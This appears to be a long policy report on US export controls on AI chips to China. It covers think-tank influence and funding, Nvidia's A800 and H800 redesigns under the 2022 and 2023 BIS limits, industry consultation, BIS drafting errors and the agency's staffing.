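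Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions. Allen follows the subject closely, though he also advises governments from outside. Much of the other testimony is anonymous or comes from the people who did the work, who have reason to remember it as important. But the job titles and dates are on record, and critics of the policy give largely the same account of who wrote it.

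It is harder to show which ideas came from the research. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) was published in January 2021, so readers can compare its recommendations with what the government did.

| Subject | Khan's advice, January 2021 | The October 2022 rule | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Deny China the most advanced ones | Restricted them | Strong: CSET alumni worked on this from the start |
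| AI chips | Allow most commercial sales | Presumed denial for China | The government went against the published advice |
| Goods made abroad with American technology | Consider controlling chips made this way | Covered some of them | Weak: the first Trump administration had done this to Huawei in 2020 |
| Allies | Avoid acting alone where other countries can supply the item | Acted before Japan and the Netherlands agreed | The government accepted a risk Khan had warned of |

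The influence of think-tank research on equipment controls is hard to doubt. According to The Wire China, the future officials were told during the presidential transition to start on these controls. But the timing also suggests that Biden's senior advisers already liked the idea and hired people who could carry it out. Research can influence policy without changing anyone's mind, by helping a government identify experts to hire and saving a year of groundwork.

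On AI chips, the government rejected Khan's main recommendation. Khan wanted China to keep buying foreign chips, because a country that depends on imports has to worry about losing them. The United States could then block sales to the Chinese military, or for uses such as surveillance, and let ordinary companies buy. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC staff came to think that AI would improve steadily as developers used more computing power. They also expected that China could combine many older chips to match a few new ones, so staying a couple of generations ahead would no longer be enough.

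The Treasury opposed strict controls, but its argument resembled Khan's on this point more than any other department's did. Its officials also thought the United States would have more leverage if China stayed dependent on American technology. Nobody has produced evidence that they took this idea from CSET, and they drew a different conclusion from it. Khan expected equipment controls to preserve China's dependence, while the Treasury expected strict controls to end it. If the Treasury had won, someone comparing documents might still have credited Khan.

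His paper lists so many options that some were bound to resemble later policy. One was to control access to cloud computing, which BIS partly did in its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. Many other people had proposed this by then, so the resemblance is weak evidence that his paper influenced the rule.

Besides think-tank research, the NSC used "informal channels" to leading AI companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment. These companies knew better than any think tank how much computing power their next models would need, but they also stood to gain if Chinese competitors couldn't buy the same chips. Unlike CSET's studies, these conversations left no record that the public could check.

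CSET later took a more open route. In January 2024 it sent BIS a formal comment on the agency's updated chip rule (CSET, 2024), which put its advice where chip companies and anyone else could read and answer it. Officials also used think tanks to explain their policies. In 2022 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, took questions about the new controls at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) 20 days after their release (*A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022).

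### Estimating sales, smuggling and Chinese output

Once the controls were in force, officials needed to know whether they worked and what would happen if the government relaxed them. Outside researchers have answered these questions most reliably when they could work from published specifications.

In August 2025 President Trump suggested that he might let Nvidia sell China a version of its next chip, the B300, with 30 to 50 percent less performance. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, compared the specifications, a comparison any engineer with the data sheets could check. He told The Wire China that even at half speed the chip would beat the H100, the best chip that the 2022 rule had blocked, and would far exceed the limits set in 2023.

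Saif Khan, who had by then left government, argued that Chinese companies could make up for slower chips by buying more of them. A company that wants the power of 10,000 full-speed chips can buy 20,000 at half speed. It would need more electricity and cables and would lose some performance, but a rich buyer might accept that. Khan's profile page at the Institute for Progress lists two studies from late 2025 on the effects of selling China Nvidia's B30A and its older H200 and H100 chips.

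Smuggling is much harder to measure. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published a report on it in March 2025 that criticised Nvidia. Within an hour, the company asked him for a meeting. Its representatives told him there was no evidence that anyone was diverting chips to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the same in public. The Wire China, however, found growing evidence of diversion.

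But evidence that smuggling exists does not show how much there is. A researcher can add up the chips in court cases, customs records and sellers' advertisements, but has to guess what share of the trade those cases represent. Suppose the public cases come to 5,000 chips. The total is 10,000 if they are half of all smuggling and 100,000 if they are a twentieth. Counting the known cases better would barely narrow that range, because nearly all the uncertainty is about how much smuggling nobody has found.

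Estimates of Chinese chip production have a similar weakness. An analyst multiplies the number of wafers a factory processes by the number of chips that fit on each wafer and the share of those chips that work, known as the yield. In an invented example, a factory processes between 1,000 and 2,000 wafers of AI chips a month, 60 chips fit on each wafer, and between 30 and 50 percent of them work. The range for a year is

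- low: 1,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.30 = 216,000 chips
- high: 2,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.50 = 720,000 chips.

Each assumption seems reasonable, but the high figure is more than three times the low one. Chinese manufacturers have no reason to publish their yields, and an outsider who gets a yield figure from a supplier may not know whether it comes from a good month or a typical one.

Officials can use a low estimate of China's chip output to argue that the controls are working, or a high one to argue that they only cost American companies sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. Two months later David Sacks, the President's adviser on AI, criticised the Biden administration for assuming that China couldn't make enough chips to export. The Wire China doesn't report where Lutnick's figure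 came from, so the figure isn't evidence that outside estimates were guiding the department.

It had also become harder for think tanks to influence the White House. In April 2025 Trump fired the NSC's senior director for technology, and the administration later closed the directorate that Chhabra had run. One former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." Far fewer people in the White House now had the job of reading technical studies and turning them into rules.

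Analysts continued to reach officials through the press and Congress. By 2026 they were also a source of information about the export-control agency, BIS. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) notes that its analyst Jacob Feldgoise contributed to a Bloomberg article on staff shortages and licensing delays at the agency.

### Who pays the researchers

CSET began with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gave another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, for a total of about $102 million. The August grant alone was more than 700 times the annual cost of BIS's chip and computer committee.

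The criticism concerns Moskovitz's other interests. He was a major investor in the first funding round of Anthropic, an AI company, in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the chip controls. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) presented these facts alongside government records about Buchanan's appointment. Senator Ted Cruz had argued in 2024 that researchers hired this way might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

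Buchanan joined the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it each month, so at least in his case a donor was not paying an official's wages. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

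CSET published *AI Chips* in April 2020 and a study of American chip exports to China that October, both before the Anthropic funding round. These dates weaken the charge that CSET developed its chip policy to protect an investment in Anthropic, but they do not rule out every conflict of interest. Lazzaro (2023), writing in *Fortune*, described Open Philanthropy, a CSET donor, as tied to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a donor's interests can affect which projects get renewed even if nobody mentions them.

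The foundation's stated aims don't match the final policy very well either. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, which explains the first grant, Open Philanthropy's staff worried that security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and thought a single-minded race for it could make accidents with AI more likely. In September 2022, three weeks before the chip rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible." The foundation was more likely choosing people whose judgement it trusted than trying to buy a policy, and those people then worked for a President with his own priorities.

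A funder still has influence through its choice of people. The foundation wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House about two years later, and the foundation made the $38.9 million grant anyway. Helen Toner, one of CSET's founding directors, had worked at the foundation. Researchers who thought chip controls were a mistake would have found it harder to raise $55 million to start a centre.

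Open Philanthropy also supported several other groups in the debate. In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute, which placed such fellows, had started with $2.9 million from the foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. A few days after the Politico report, Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, described several new groups that had grown out of the same movement, effective altruism, which puts a high priority on preventing an AI catastrophe. In May 2025 the foundation funded a project at the Institute for Security and Technology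 (IST) on why chip controls fail. IST (2025) announced that it would study how people evade the rules and propose better enforcement.

If three think tanks agree that BIS should tighten a rule, officials may count that as three independent opinions. But if the think tanks share a funder and their staff used to work together, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. Officials can address this by examining the data and reasoning in each study, which think tanks publish. Outsiders can't check a company's private briefing in this way.

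Companies pay for research as well. Khan and colleagues cite a study, commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which found that government spending on chip research encourages companies to spend more of their own money. The association's members stood to receive some of the government money. Khan and colleagues told readers who had paid for the study, which is about the right way to treat it. A think tank with chipmakers among its donors would have a similar conflict of interest over export limits, and readers couldn't tell from the donors' names alone whether it had softened its advice.

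Former officials have another kind of stake. Khan helped design the Biden controls, and in 2025 he argued against weakening them. He knows what they were meant to do, but he would also share the blame if they proved to be a mistake. Five people told The Wire China that Nvidia's representatives had dismissed supporters of the controls in private meetings as dumb or uninformed.

### Analysts who sell their research

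Some of the best technical information comes from firms that sell it. SemiAnalysis is a consultancy that covers chips and data centres, and its customers include investors and technology companies. CSET's study relied on older firms of this kind for market shares and factory data. These firms can afford to track individual factories and suppliers because their customers use the results to make expensive decisions.

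Research firms that sell to investors have a good reason to be accurate. An investor who loses money on a wrong production estimate may cancel the subscription, whereas a think tank can be wrong about Chinese output for years without losing a donor. But a research firm that also sells to chipmakers needs them to keep buying its work and sharing information, so it may be slow to publish something that would lead BIS to restrict a customer's best product. Investors in that company might also pay to know about a likely restriction before the government does.

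The detailed versions of this research are expensive and confidential, which is a problem for officials because outsiders can't easily check a figure that ends up in a rule. Knowing the industry well also doesn't make someone good at predicting policy. Doug O'Laughlin, the president of SemiAnalysis, told The Wire China that the decision to stop selling AI chips to China altogether was one of the biggest surprises of 2022.

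### Orders, unreleased designs and secrets

Outside researchers usually learn about a chip when the manufacturer announces it, which may be long after the company's engineers settled the design. A think tank can warn that a rule has a gap, but it can't see whether a company already has a product that would escape the rule.

Think-tank researchers also can't see customer orders. Company accounts might show how much revenue came from China, but not which buyer took 5,000 chips or where the buyer installed them. An analyst who suspects that a company in Malaysia is buying for a Chinese one may find a shared address or director in public records, but can't demand the invoice, as BIS can.

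Researchers without a clearance also can't read intelligence reports on what the Chinese military does with its chips. The 1995 computer study lacked this kind of information, and better market data would not have supplied it. BIS's emerging-technology unit now combines intelligence with global trade data, so it can in principle test a think tank's estimate against both.

The CSET researchers who moved into government gained access to secrets of this kind, and some later returned to research. They can't publish what they learned, but it must affect what they believe. When a former official gives a firm opinion based on little public evidence, readers can't tell whether it rests on a classified report or just on confidence.

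## Since 2022: what chipmakers know that the agency does not

Former think-tank researchers helped write the chip rule that BIS issued on October 7, 2022, but they could not see what Nvidia's engineers were working on. The rule stopped Nvidia from selling the A100, then one of the leading AI chips, to China without a licence. By November Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, a nearly identical chip that fell outside the new limits. BIS did not revise the limits until October 2023. The limits and most of the chip data are public, so anyone can check the calculations.

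### Two limits and the A100

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip reached two limits. One was a processing speed score of 4,800, which exporters calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could do per second, in trillions (TOPS), by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can usually do 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

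The other limit, 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), applied to how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting transfers to and from ordinary working memory. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to keep sending each other results.

In its data sheet for the A100, Nvidia (2021) gives all the figures an exporter needed:

- 16-bit numbers: 312 × 16 = 4,992
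- 8-bit numbers: 624 × 8 = 4,992
- 64-bit numbers: 19.5 × 64 = 1,248
- data transfer: 600 GB/s over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips, plus 64 GB/s over the standard connection to the rest of the computer, or 664 GB/s in all.

Exporters had to use the highest result, so the A100 scored 4,992 and exceeded both limits. The sheet also lists speeds twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS told exporters to ignore those.

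BIS probably chose its limits with the A100 in mind. The processing-speed limit is 96 percent of the chip's score, and the data-transfer limit is exactly its NVLink speed. An official could have found both of the chip's figures in a short public brochure, but the brochure doesn't show which one Nvidia could lower without ruining the product.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia lowered the transfer rate. Lenovo's product guide, *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, lists the same processing speeds for the A800 as for the A100, which again gives 4,992. But it lists NVLink at 400 GB/s, as does Nvidia's sheet for a workstation version. With the standard connection added, the A800's total is 464 GB/s. BIS restricted only chips that reached both limits, so lowering the transfer rate was enough to keep the A800 outside the rule.

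An Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. The second point mattered because BIS also restricted chips that users could program to run faster.

Nvidia then did the same to the H100, the A100's successor, and called the new chip the H800. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*, citing Reuters, put its transfer rate at around 300 GB/s, but other published specifications give 400 GB/s. Nvidia would not disclose the exact differences between the H100 and the H800, though it confirmed that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800.

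Buyers may have lost little performance from the slower links. Suppose an A100 spends 80 seconds of a 100-second job calculating and 20 waiting for data from other chips. If the links run at 400 GB/s instead of 600, the waiting takes 30 seconds and the job takes 110, or 10 percent longer. If the chip spends half its time waiting, the job takes 25 percent longer. Engineers can often send data while the chip is calculating, which would reduce the loss. Nvidia helps customers run such jobs, so it would have had a good idea of the real figures.

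Nvidia also had a head start, because BIS had notified it and AMD of new licence requirements in late August 2022, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes. Nvidia said the A800 went into production in the third quarter. Even if it meant its own fiscal third quarter, which ended on October 30, production began at most about three weeks after the public rule.

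### The limits of October 2023

A year later BIS removed the transfer limit. In a press release, it attributed the change to public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the first rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It had learned that some chips the 2022 rule did not restrict were nearly as good for training AI models as the restricted ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old speed calculation with total processing performance (TPP):

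TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Chipmakers count this as two operations on their data sheets, which is why the formula has a 2. For the A100, TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its old score.

BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors counts.) Nvidia gives the A100's area as 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the limits worked like this:

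| TPP | Performance density | To sell the chip to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, refusal presumed |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days |

Officials said the density limit would catch the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. But the A800's TPP of 4,992 is above 4,800, so removing the transfer limit was enough to catch it. The density limit was more useful against smaller chips. If Nvidia had cut the A100's design in half, each half would have had a TPP of 2,496, which is below the main limit, and a customer could have bought twice as many. Each half would still have had a density of 6.04, which is too high.

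The new limits also left room for redesign. A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 2,350 and an area of 800 mm² would have a density of 2.94 and fall outside every row of the table. It would have a little under half the A100's speed, but since BIS no longer limited data transfer, its maker could give it very fast links. *All In* (2023), from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, described the revision as a signal to chip designers not to bother making powerful chips for the Chinese market because the rules would catch up. Nvidia later designed the H20 for China anyway, with reduced processing speed but fast links and plenty of memory.

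### What Nvidia knew first

A chipmaker has four kinds of information that BIS lacks or gets late:

- **Its product plans.** Nvidia knew about the A800 before anyone outside could compare it with the rule.
- **Which features it can cut cheaply.** An outside engineer could have guessed that the transfer rate was one of them, but Nvidia could measure how much customers would lose.
- **What customers want.** In August 2022 Nvidia expected $400 million in quarterly sales from China that the first restrictions put at risk, according to Fortune (2023). It also knew which customers would accept a slower chip and at what price.
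- **What its rivals can make.** Intel also released a reduced version of an AI chip, the Gaudi2, within months of the 2022 rule, so customers had at least one other American chip to consider, and Nvidia would probably have heard what they thought of it.

The government is better placed than Nvidia to know about a Chinese rival with military customers. When BIS revised the limits in 2023, it also restricted two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries. Intelligence agencies could have known things about them that Nvidia did not.

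### How companies make their case

A company can brief officials privately, send a written comment, work through an advisory committee or trade association, or complain to Congress. Private briefings are the hardest of these for the public to follow. Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800, and the department declined to comment, so it isn't clear whether BIS knew about the chip before it went on sale.

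Lobbying reports show only part of this. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, companies and their lobbyists file quarterly reports that list the issues they lobbied on, the agencies they contacted and how much they spent. They don't have to name the officials they met or describe what they said. The act covers contacts with political appointees and other senior officials but not with most career staff, so an Nvidia engineer could explain a chip to a BIS engineer without Nvidia or BIS having to report the meeting as a lobbying contact.

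Public comments are much better documented. BIS received 43 on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics. It did not name the commenters in its replies, but the public docket usually names them. Companies could mark trade secrets as confidential if they also supplied a public version. This is a reasonable compromise between a private briefing and full disclosure.

| What commenters argued | What BIS did in October 2023 |
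|---|---|
| The speed calculation was ambiguous | Agreed and rewrote it |
| A catch-all phrase made it unclear how to classify some goods | Agreed and added separate paragraphs to nine list entries |
| A nearly worldwide control on know-how for AI computers looked accidental | Agreed and removed it |
| A civilian product with a single restricted chip should be exempt | Refused, to prevent evasion |
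| Controls on foreign-made goods would drive buyers away from American technology | Refused to narrow them |
| Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad | Shared the concern and asked for ideas |

BIS agreed more readily on technical points than on policy. The last comment was an argument for tighter control, and BIS said it was still evaluating how to respond. Other commenters warned about American financiers who helped Chinese chip companies, or about engineers who might give up their citizenship to work for those companies. Few exporters would raise such points, so the open docket gave BIS some of the opposing views that the advisory committees lack.

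A member of Congress also passed on to BIS a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage. It did not name the member or the constituent in its reply.

BIS says it consulted its advisory committees before October 7, 2022, and engaged with them "extensively" on the new limits afterwards. It credits its chip and computer committee, the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, with helping to write the notes on how to calculate TPP. They had considered another practitioner's guide, like the one for APP, but decided that a simpler formula would be better. BIS did not say whose engineers took part or whether any worked for Nvidia. It also did not say whether anyone on a committee had warned it in 2022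 that a maker could slow a chip's links and leave the rest of the chip unchanged.

### Toolmakers

The companies that make chipmaking machines, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, argued instead that factories can often buy machines from Japan or Europe, so a control that binds only American companies may just send the order to a foreign competitor. In an October 13, 2022 briefing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) answered that the newly controlled machines were produced only in the United States.

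Toolmakers would have been well placed to dispute this, because they compete with the foreign suppliers for individual production steps. But people can disagree about what counts as a substitute, as they could under the 1972 test of comparable quality. A Japanese machine might deposit the same metal more slowly, or well enough for an older chip but not for a new one.

A commenter also said that the controls had given a significant boost to Chinese suppliers of materials. BIS accepted that Chinese suppliers might try to fill gaps and asked the public for specific information about what they could make. In April 2024 it moved partway towards the toolmakers' position. It promised case-by-case review for certain machines if an uncontrolled machine performed the same function, because refusing the licence might then do nothing for national security. The 2022 statement may still have been right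 at the time, since a substitute can appear later and BIS gave no examples.

Toolmakers also know which spare parts a Chinese factory will run out of first. Officials who want a control to work would find this very useful, but toolmakers have little reason to volunteer it. BIS did recognise that parts matter. It refused a commenter's request to allow parts and repairs, under the usual exceptions, for equipment shipped before the 2022 rule, because the parts would help keep the equipment running.

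### Former officials

Companies also hire people who used to write or apply the rules. Kevin Wolf ran Export Administration from 2010 to early 2017 and then became a partner at the law firm Akin Gump. Someone with his experience knows which arguments BIS has accepted and can tell a client that a proposal is hopeless before anyone spends time on it.

Federal law permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific case, such as a licence application, in which they took a substantial part. The ban generally does not apply to broad rules. Senior officials must wait a year before trying to influence their old department for a client, but they can usually advise the client privately during that time. So a former official can help a company respond to a rule the official helped write.

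When experienced staff leave BIS, companies can gain an advantage over the agency by hiring them for their institutional knowledge. Their advice can also improve compliance. A foreign manufacturer with no export lawyer is more likely to break a complicated rule by accident, and commenters on the 2022 rule warned that many would. But former officials know the regulations better than the hardware, and they can't replace engineers on questions about how a chip works.

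### Industry's case for consultation

The companies mainly argue that export controls on chips are too complicated for officials to write alone. A chip passes through many companies and countries before it reaches a customer, and the rules cover chips, computers, machines, software and know-how. One commenter wrote that the 2022 rule affected tens of millions of separate items. Another thought only a small group of people who understood both semiconductors and export law could follow it. Other companies would then either break the rule unknowingly or stop selling harmless goods to be safe.

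Companies also point out that mistakes are hard to undo. A Chinese customer who can't get an American part may redesign a product to avoid American parts altogether, and may not come back when BIS corrects the rule. Commenters argued that American companies often reinvest their revenue from China in research. If foreign competitors take those sales, they get the money for research instead, and the United States may eventually lose the technical lead that the controls are meant to protect. The Export Control Reform Act requires full consideration of the economic effects, and the companies have much of the information needed to estimate them.

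Commenters said BIS could get most of this right by asking first. Engineers could test a draft rule against real products and report which ones it covers. A member of a technical committee might spend an afternoon finding an ambiguity that would otherwise take thousands of exporters months to sort out. Commenters accepted that emergencies sometimes leave no time for consultation, but wanted it whenever possible.

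BIS agreed that consultation is useful but said the 2022 rule had been too urgent for a longer process. It argued that delaying the effective date by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and machines. At the rate Nvidia expected, six months of sales would have come to $800 million even without a rush. BIS did not mention another problem with consultation, which is that a company consulted about a limit learns roughly where it will be and can start redesigning its product before the rule comes out.

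BIS can reduce this risk by asking about a technology without revealing the limit it is considering. That works for questions such as how people measure processing speed, but less well when BIS needs a company to say whether a particular limit would hurt the company.

### Testing the case on BIS's mistakes

The 2022 speed calculation supports the companies' case. Commenters complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry, and BIS agreed. The definition of bit length, the highest of any input or output, was also a problem. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in 32 bits. A hypothetical chip that does 200 trillion such operations a second scores 3,200 if the exporter uses 16 bits and 6,400 if the exporter uses 32, so it could be under or over the limit. In 2023 BIS said to use the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication, which gives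 3,200. A chip engineer might well have spotted the ambiguity in a draft.

Companies were partly right that the rules caught harmless goods. The accidental control on know-how for AI computers would have required licences for every country except Canada. BIS also had to explain that its new entry for AI computers wasn't meant to cover routers, network switches or DNA-sequencing machines. But some of the breadth was deliberate. CSET notes that the 2023 limits covered powerful gaming chips as well as chips for training the most advanced AI. BIS knew this and let companies sell many of the gaming chips to China after notifying it.

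The next round of mistakes is less helpful to the industry's argument. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), published that April, BIS corrected a series of errors in its 2023 rules:

- It had left masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the patterned plates used to print the most advanced chips, out of a control on Americans' work for Chinese chip factories.
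- It had accidentally loosened controls on some computers. A certain kind of computer needed a licence for every country except Canada, but if it contained a restricted AI chip, it no longer needed one for many destinations.
- It had referred exporters in ten list entries to a note that did not exist.
- It had deleted a sentence from the encryption rules because of a mistake in its own editing instructions.

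A chip engineer would probably have noticed the missing masks. But companies that sold masks or computers had no financial reason to report an error that made exporting easier. Exporters are most useful for finding rules that are too strict, because those rules cost them money. To find rules that are too loose, BIS needs its own engineers, the reviewing agencies or independent analysts to read the draft.

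The other two errors had little to do with hardware, and a careful editor could have found them. BIS made all four errors in a rule it had prepared over a year, after reading 43 comments and working with its committees, so more consultation alone would not have been enough to prevent them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) sent comments on the corrections at the end of April. The Bureau of Industry and Security was still correcting its main chip entry in February 2025, when it published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), less than a month after another rule had changed the entry.

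The most consequential weakness was the one that allowed the A800, and it came from a limit that worked exactly as BIS had written it. Nvidia's engineers understood this weakness best and stood to earn the most from it. If BIS had asked them in September 2022 whether the two limits were clear, they could have truthfully said yes without mentioning it.

### Which claims BIS could check

BIS can check many claims about a finished chip by measuring it. A laboratory can time the chip's calculations, test its links and open the package to measure the silicon. It can also try to undo a restriction, such as the A800's slower links, a test that nobody ran on FLIR's "handshake."

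BIS mostly relies on the manufacturer's documents. In both 2022 and 2023 it told exporters to assume the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. This is sensible for an ordinary product, because a company that wants to sell chips has no reason to understate their speed. It is riskier for a chip that the company designed to fit just under a limit, because slightly understating its speed could be worth a great deal of money. BIS should therefore test these chips first.

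Since April 2024, companies that notify BIS of a sale under the 25-day procedure have had to supply the chip's TPP and performance density. They must also send a data sheet or other document that shows what they designed the chip for and how they market it. BIS can compare this information with a sample, and it has a written record if the company misled it.

A national laboratory could also have tested the 2022 transfer limit before BIS adopted it. It could have trained the same model on two groups of A100s, one with normal links and one with slower links, and compared the training times. The result would have depended on the model and on how well the engineers had divided the work among the chips. Still, a few trials would probably have shown whether the transfer rate was a good measure to rely on.

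Product plans are harder to check because there is nothing to measure yet. BIS can require companies to answer industry surveys under the Defense Production Act, and could use one to ask each chip designer what it expects to sell to China over the next two years. Lying would risk prosecution, but a company could answer honestly and then design something new the following month, so BIS would have to ask again after every change in the rules.

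A company's rivals may be able to tell BIS what the company won't say about itself. An engineer at AMD or Intel could probably have told BIS which feature of the A100 Nvidia would cut first. But Intel was also making a reduced chip for China, so it had its own reasons to favor a limit that still allowed such chips. A company that doesn't sell to China would be a better source, if BIS could find one that knew the technology.

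BIS could check a claim about foreign supply by buying the foreign chip and testing it. But a chipmaking machine may cost millions of dollars and fill a room, so for machines BIS would do better to ask the Japanese or Dutch government what its companies sell, or to interview staff at a factory that has used both the American and the foreign machine.

Financial claims need more care. Nvidia disclosed its $400 million estimate to investors, and companies can face lawsuits or penalties for misleading them, so the estimate is more trustworthy than a number given in a private briefing. BIS could also have compared it with orders and shipping records. But Nvidia was estimating what it might lose if customers did not accept a substitute, and it began selling them a substitute within months.

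Companies' predictions about their research spending are the hardest to verify. If a company says that losing sales to China will force it to cut its research budget, BIS can inspect the budget but can't see what the company would have spent otherwise. BIS could at least ask for the prediction in writing, with dates and amounts, and compare it with the company's accounts a year later.

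## 2013 to 2026: the agency's own staff and budget

BIS needs its own staff to arrange chip tests, industry surveys and comparisons of companies' forecasts with their later accounts. Most of this work would fall to Export Administration, the unit that writes the rules and decides on licences. That unit had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, although BIS's budget roughly doubled in that time.

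These figures come from GAO's June 2025 audit, which Senator Charles Schumer requested. Over 16 months the auditors examined BIS's budget requests, staffing data and 15 measures of its workload, interviewed officials, and compared the agency's planning with federal guidance. The audit is good evidence of the staff's workload, but the auditors did not check whether the agency's licensing decisions were technically sound.

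### Where the new positions went

Congress gave BIS $97 million more in fiscal 2024 than in fiscal 2013, an increase of 104 percent, or 52 percent after inflation. About 60 percent of the increase came in 2022 and 2023. BIS used it mainly to enforce controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office that looks for foreign threats in technology Americans buy, such as Chinese software in cars.

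| Part of BIS | Positions, fiscal 2013 | Positions, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Supply-chain technology office | 0 | 104 |
| Other management | 15 | 16 |
| Total | 403 | 585 |

Over roughly the same period, the number of licence applications BIS processed in a year rose from 24,782 to 37,943. For each position in Export Administration, that is

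- fiscal 2013: 24,782 ÷ 217 = 114 applications
- fiscal 2023: 37,943 ÷ 218 = 174 applications, or 52 percent more.

The second line combines GAO's latest workload figures, from 2023, with its latest staffing figures, from 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* also lists 218 positions for 2023, so the mismatch doesn't change the result. But it reports that staff worked the equivalent of only 191 full-time jobs that year, which raises the load to 199 applications per full-time employee. At 1,800 working hours a year, that allows about nine hours per application if they did nothing else.

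In fiscal 2023 BIS also processed about 72,000 requests from importers for exemptions from steel and aluminium tariffs, a job that did not exist in 2013. Export Administration also reviews foreign investments and helps carry out the chemical weapons treaty. Officials have to research each foreign party that BIS adds to the Entity List, whose members generally can't receive controlled American goods without a licence. BIS added 185 parties in 2013 and 465 in 2023.

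While licence applications rose 53 percent, requests to classify a product fell by a third and reviews of which department controls an item fell by 84 percent. Together with rulings on whether a transaction needed a licence, these came to 33,784 cases in 2013 and 45,245 in 2023, an increase of 34 percent. The total is probably a fairer measure of growth than applications alone, though it treats every case as equal work. Some of the new applications were also unrelated to advanced technology, because BIS took over licensing exports of certain firearms from the State Department in 2020.

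### The missing plan

BIS does not know how many people it needs. Federal guidance tells agencies to plan their workforce two or three years ahead, and GAO thinks a good plan should start from what the staff do, how often they do it and how long each task takes. BIS last did this analysis in 2016, for a budget strategy that was to run from fiscal 2018 to 2022. GAO found no mention of the strategy in BIS's budget requests after fiscal 2017, and BIS could not confirm what had happened to the strategy because the people who had worked on it had left. The consulting firm Deloitte later estimated how many staff the new supply-chain office would need, but its study didn't cover licensing or enforcement.

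Officials told GAO that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead, and that legal limits on spending often made them ask for much less than they wanted. Those limits are a fair reason for a small request, but BIS could still have calculated what it needed. BIS also gave GAO a March 2024 document that called for more enforcement and technical experts. BIS said a staffing model had produced the numbers, but did not give the auditors the model. GAO left the numbers out of its audit because BIS called them highly preliminary.

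BIS's existing measures count cases but not the time each one takes, so they can't fill the gap. A routine repeat order and the sale of 1,000 AI chips each count as one application.

### How many engineers, and what they earn

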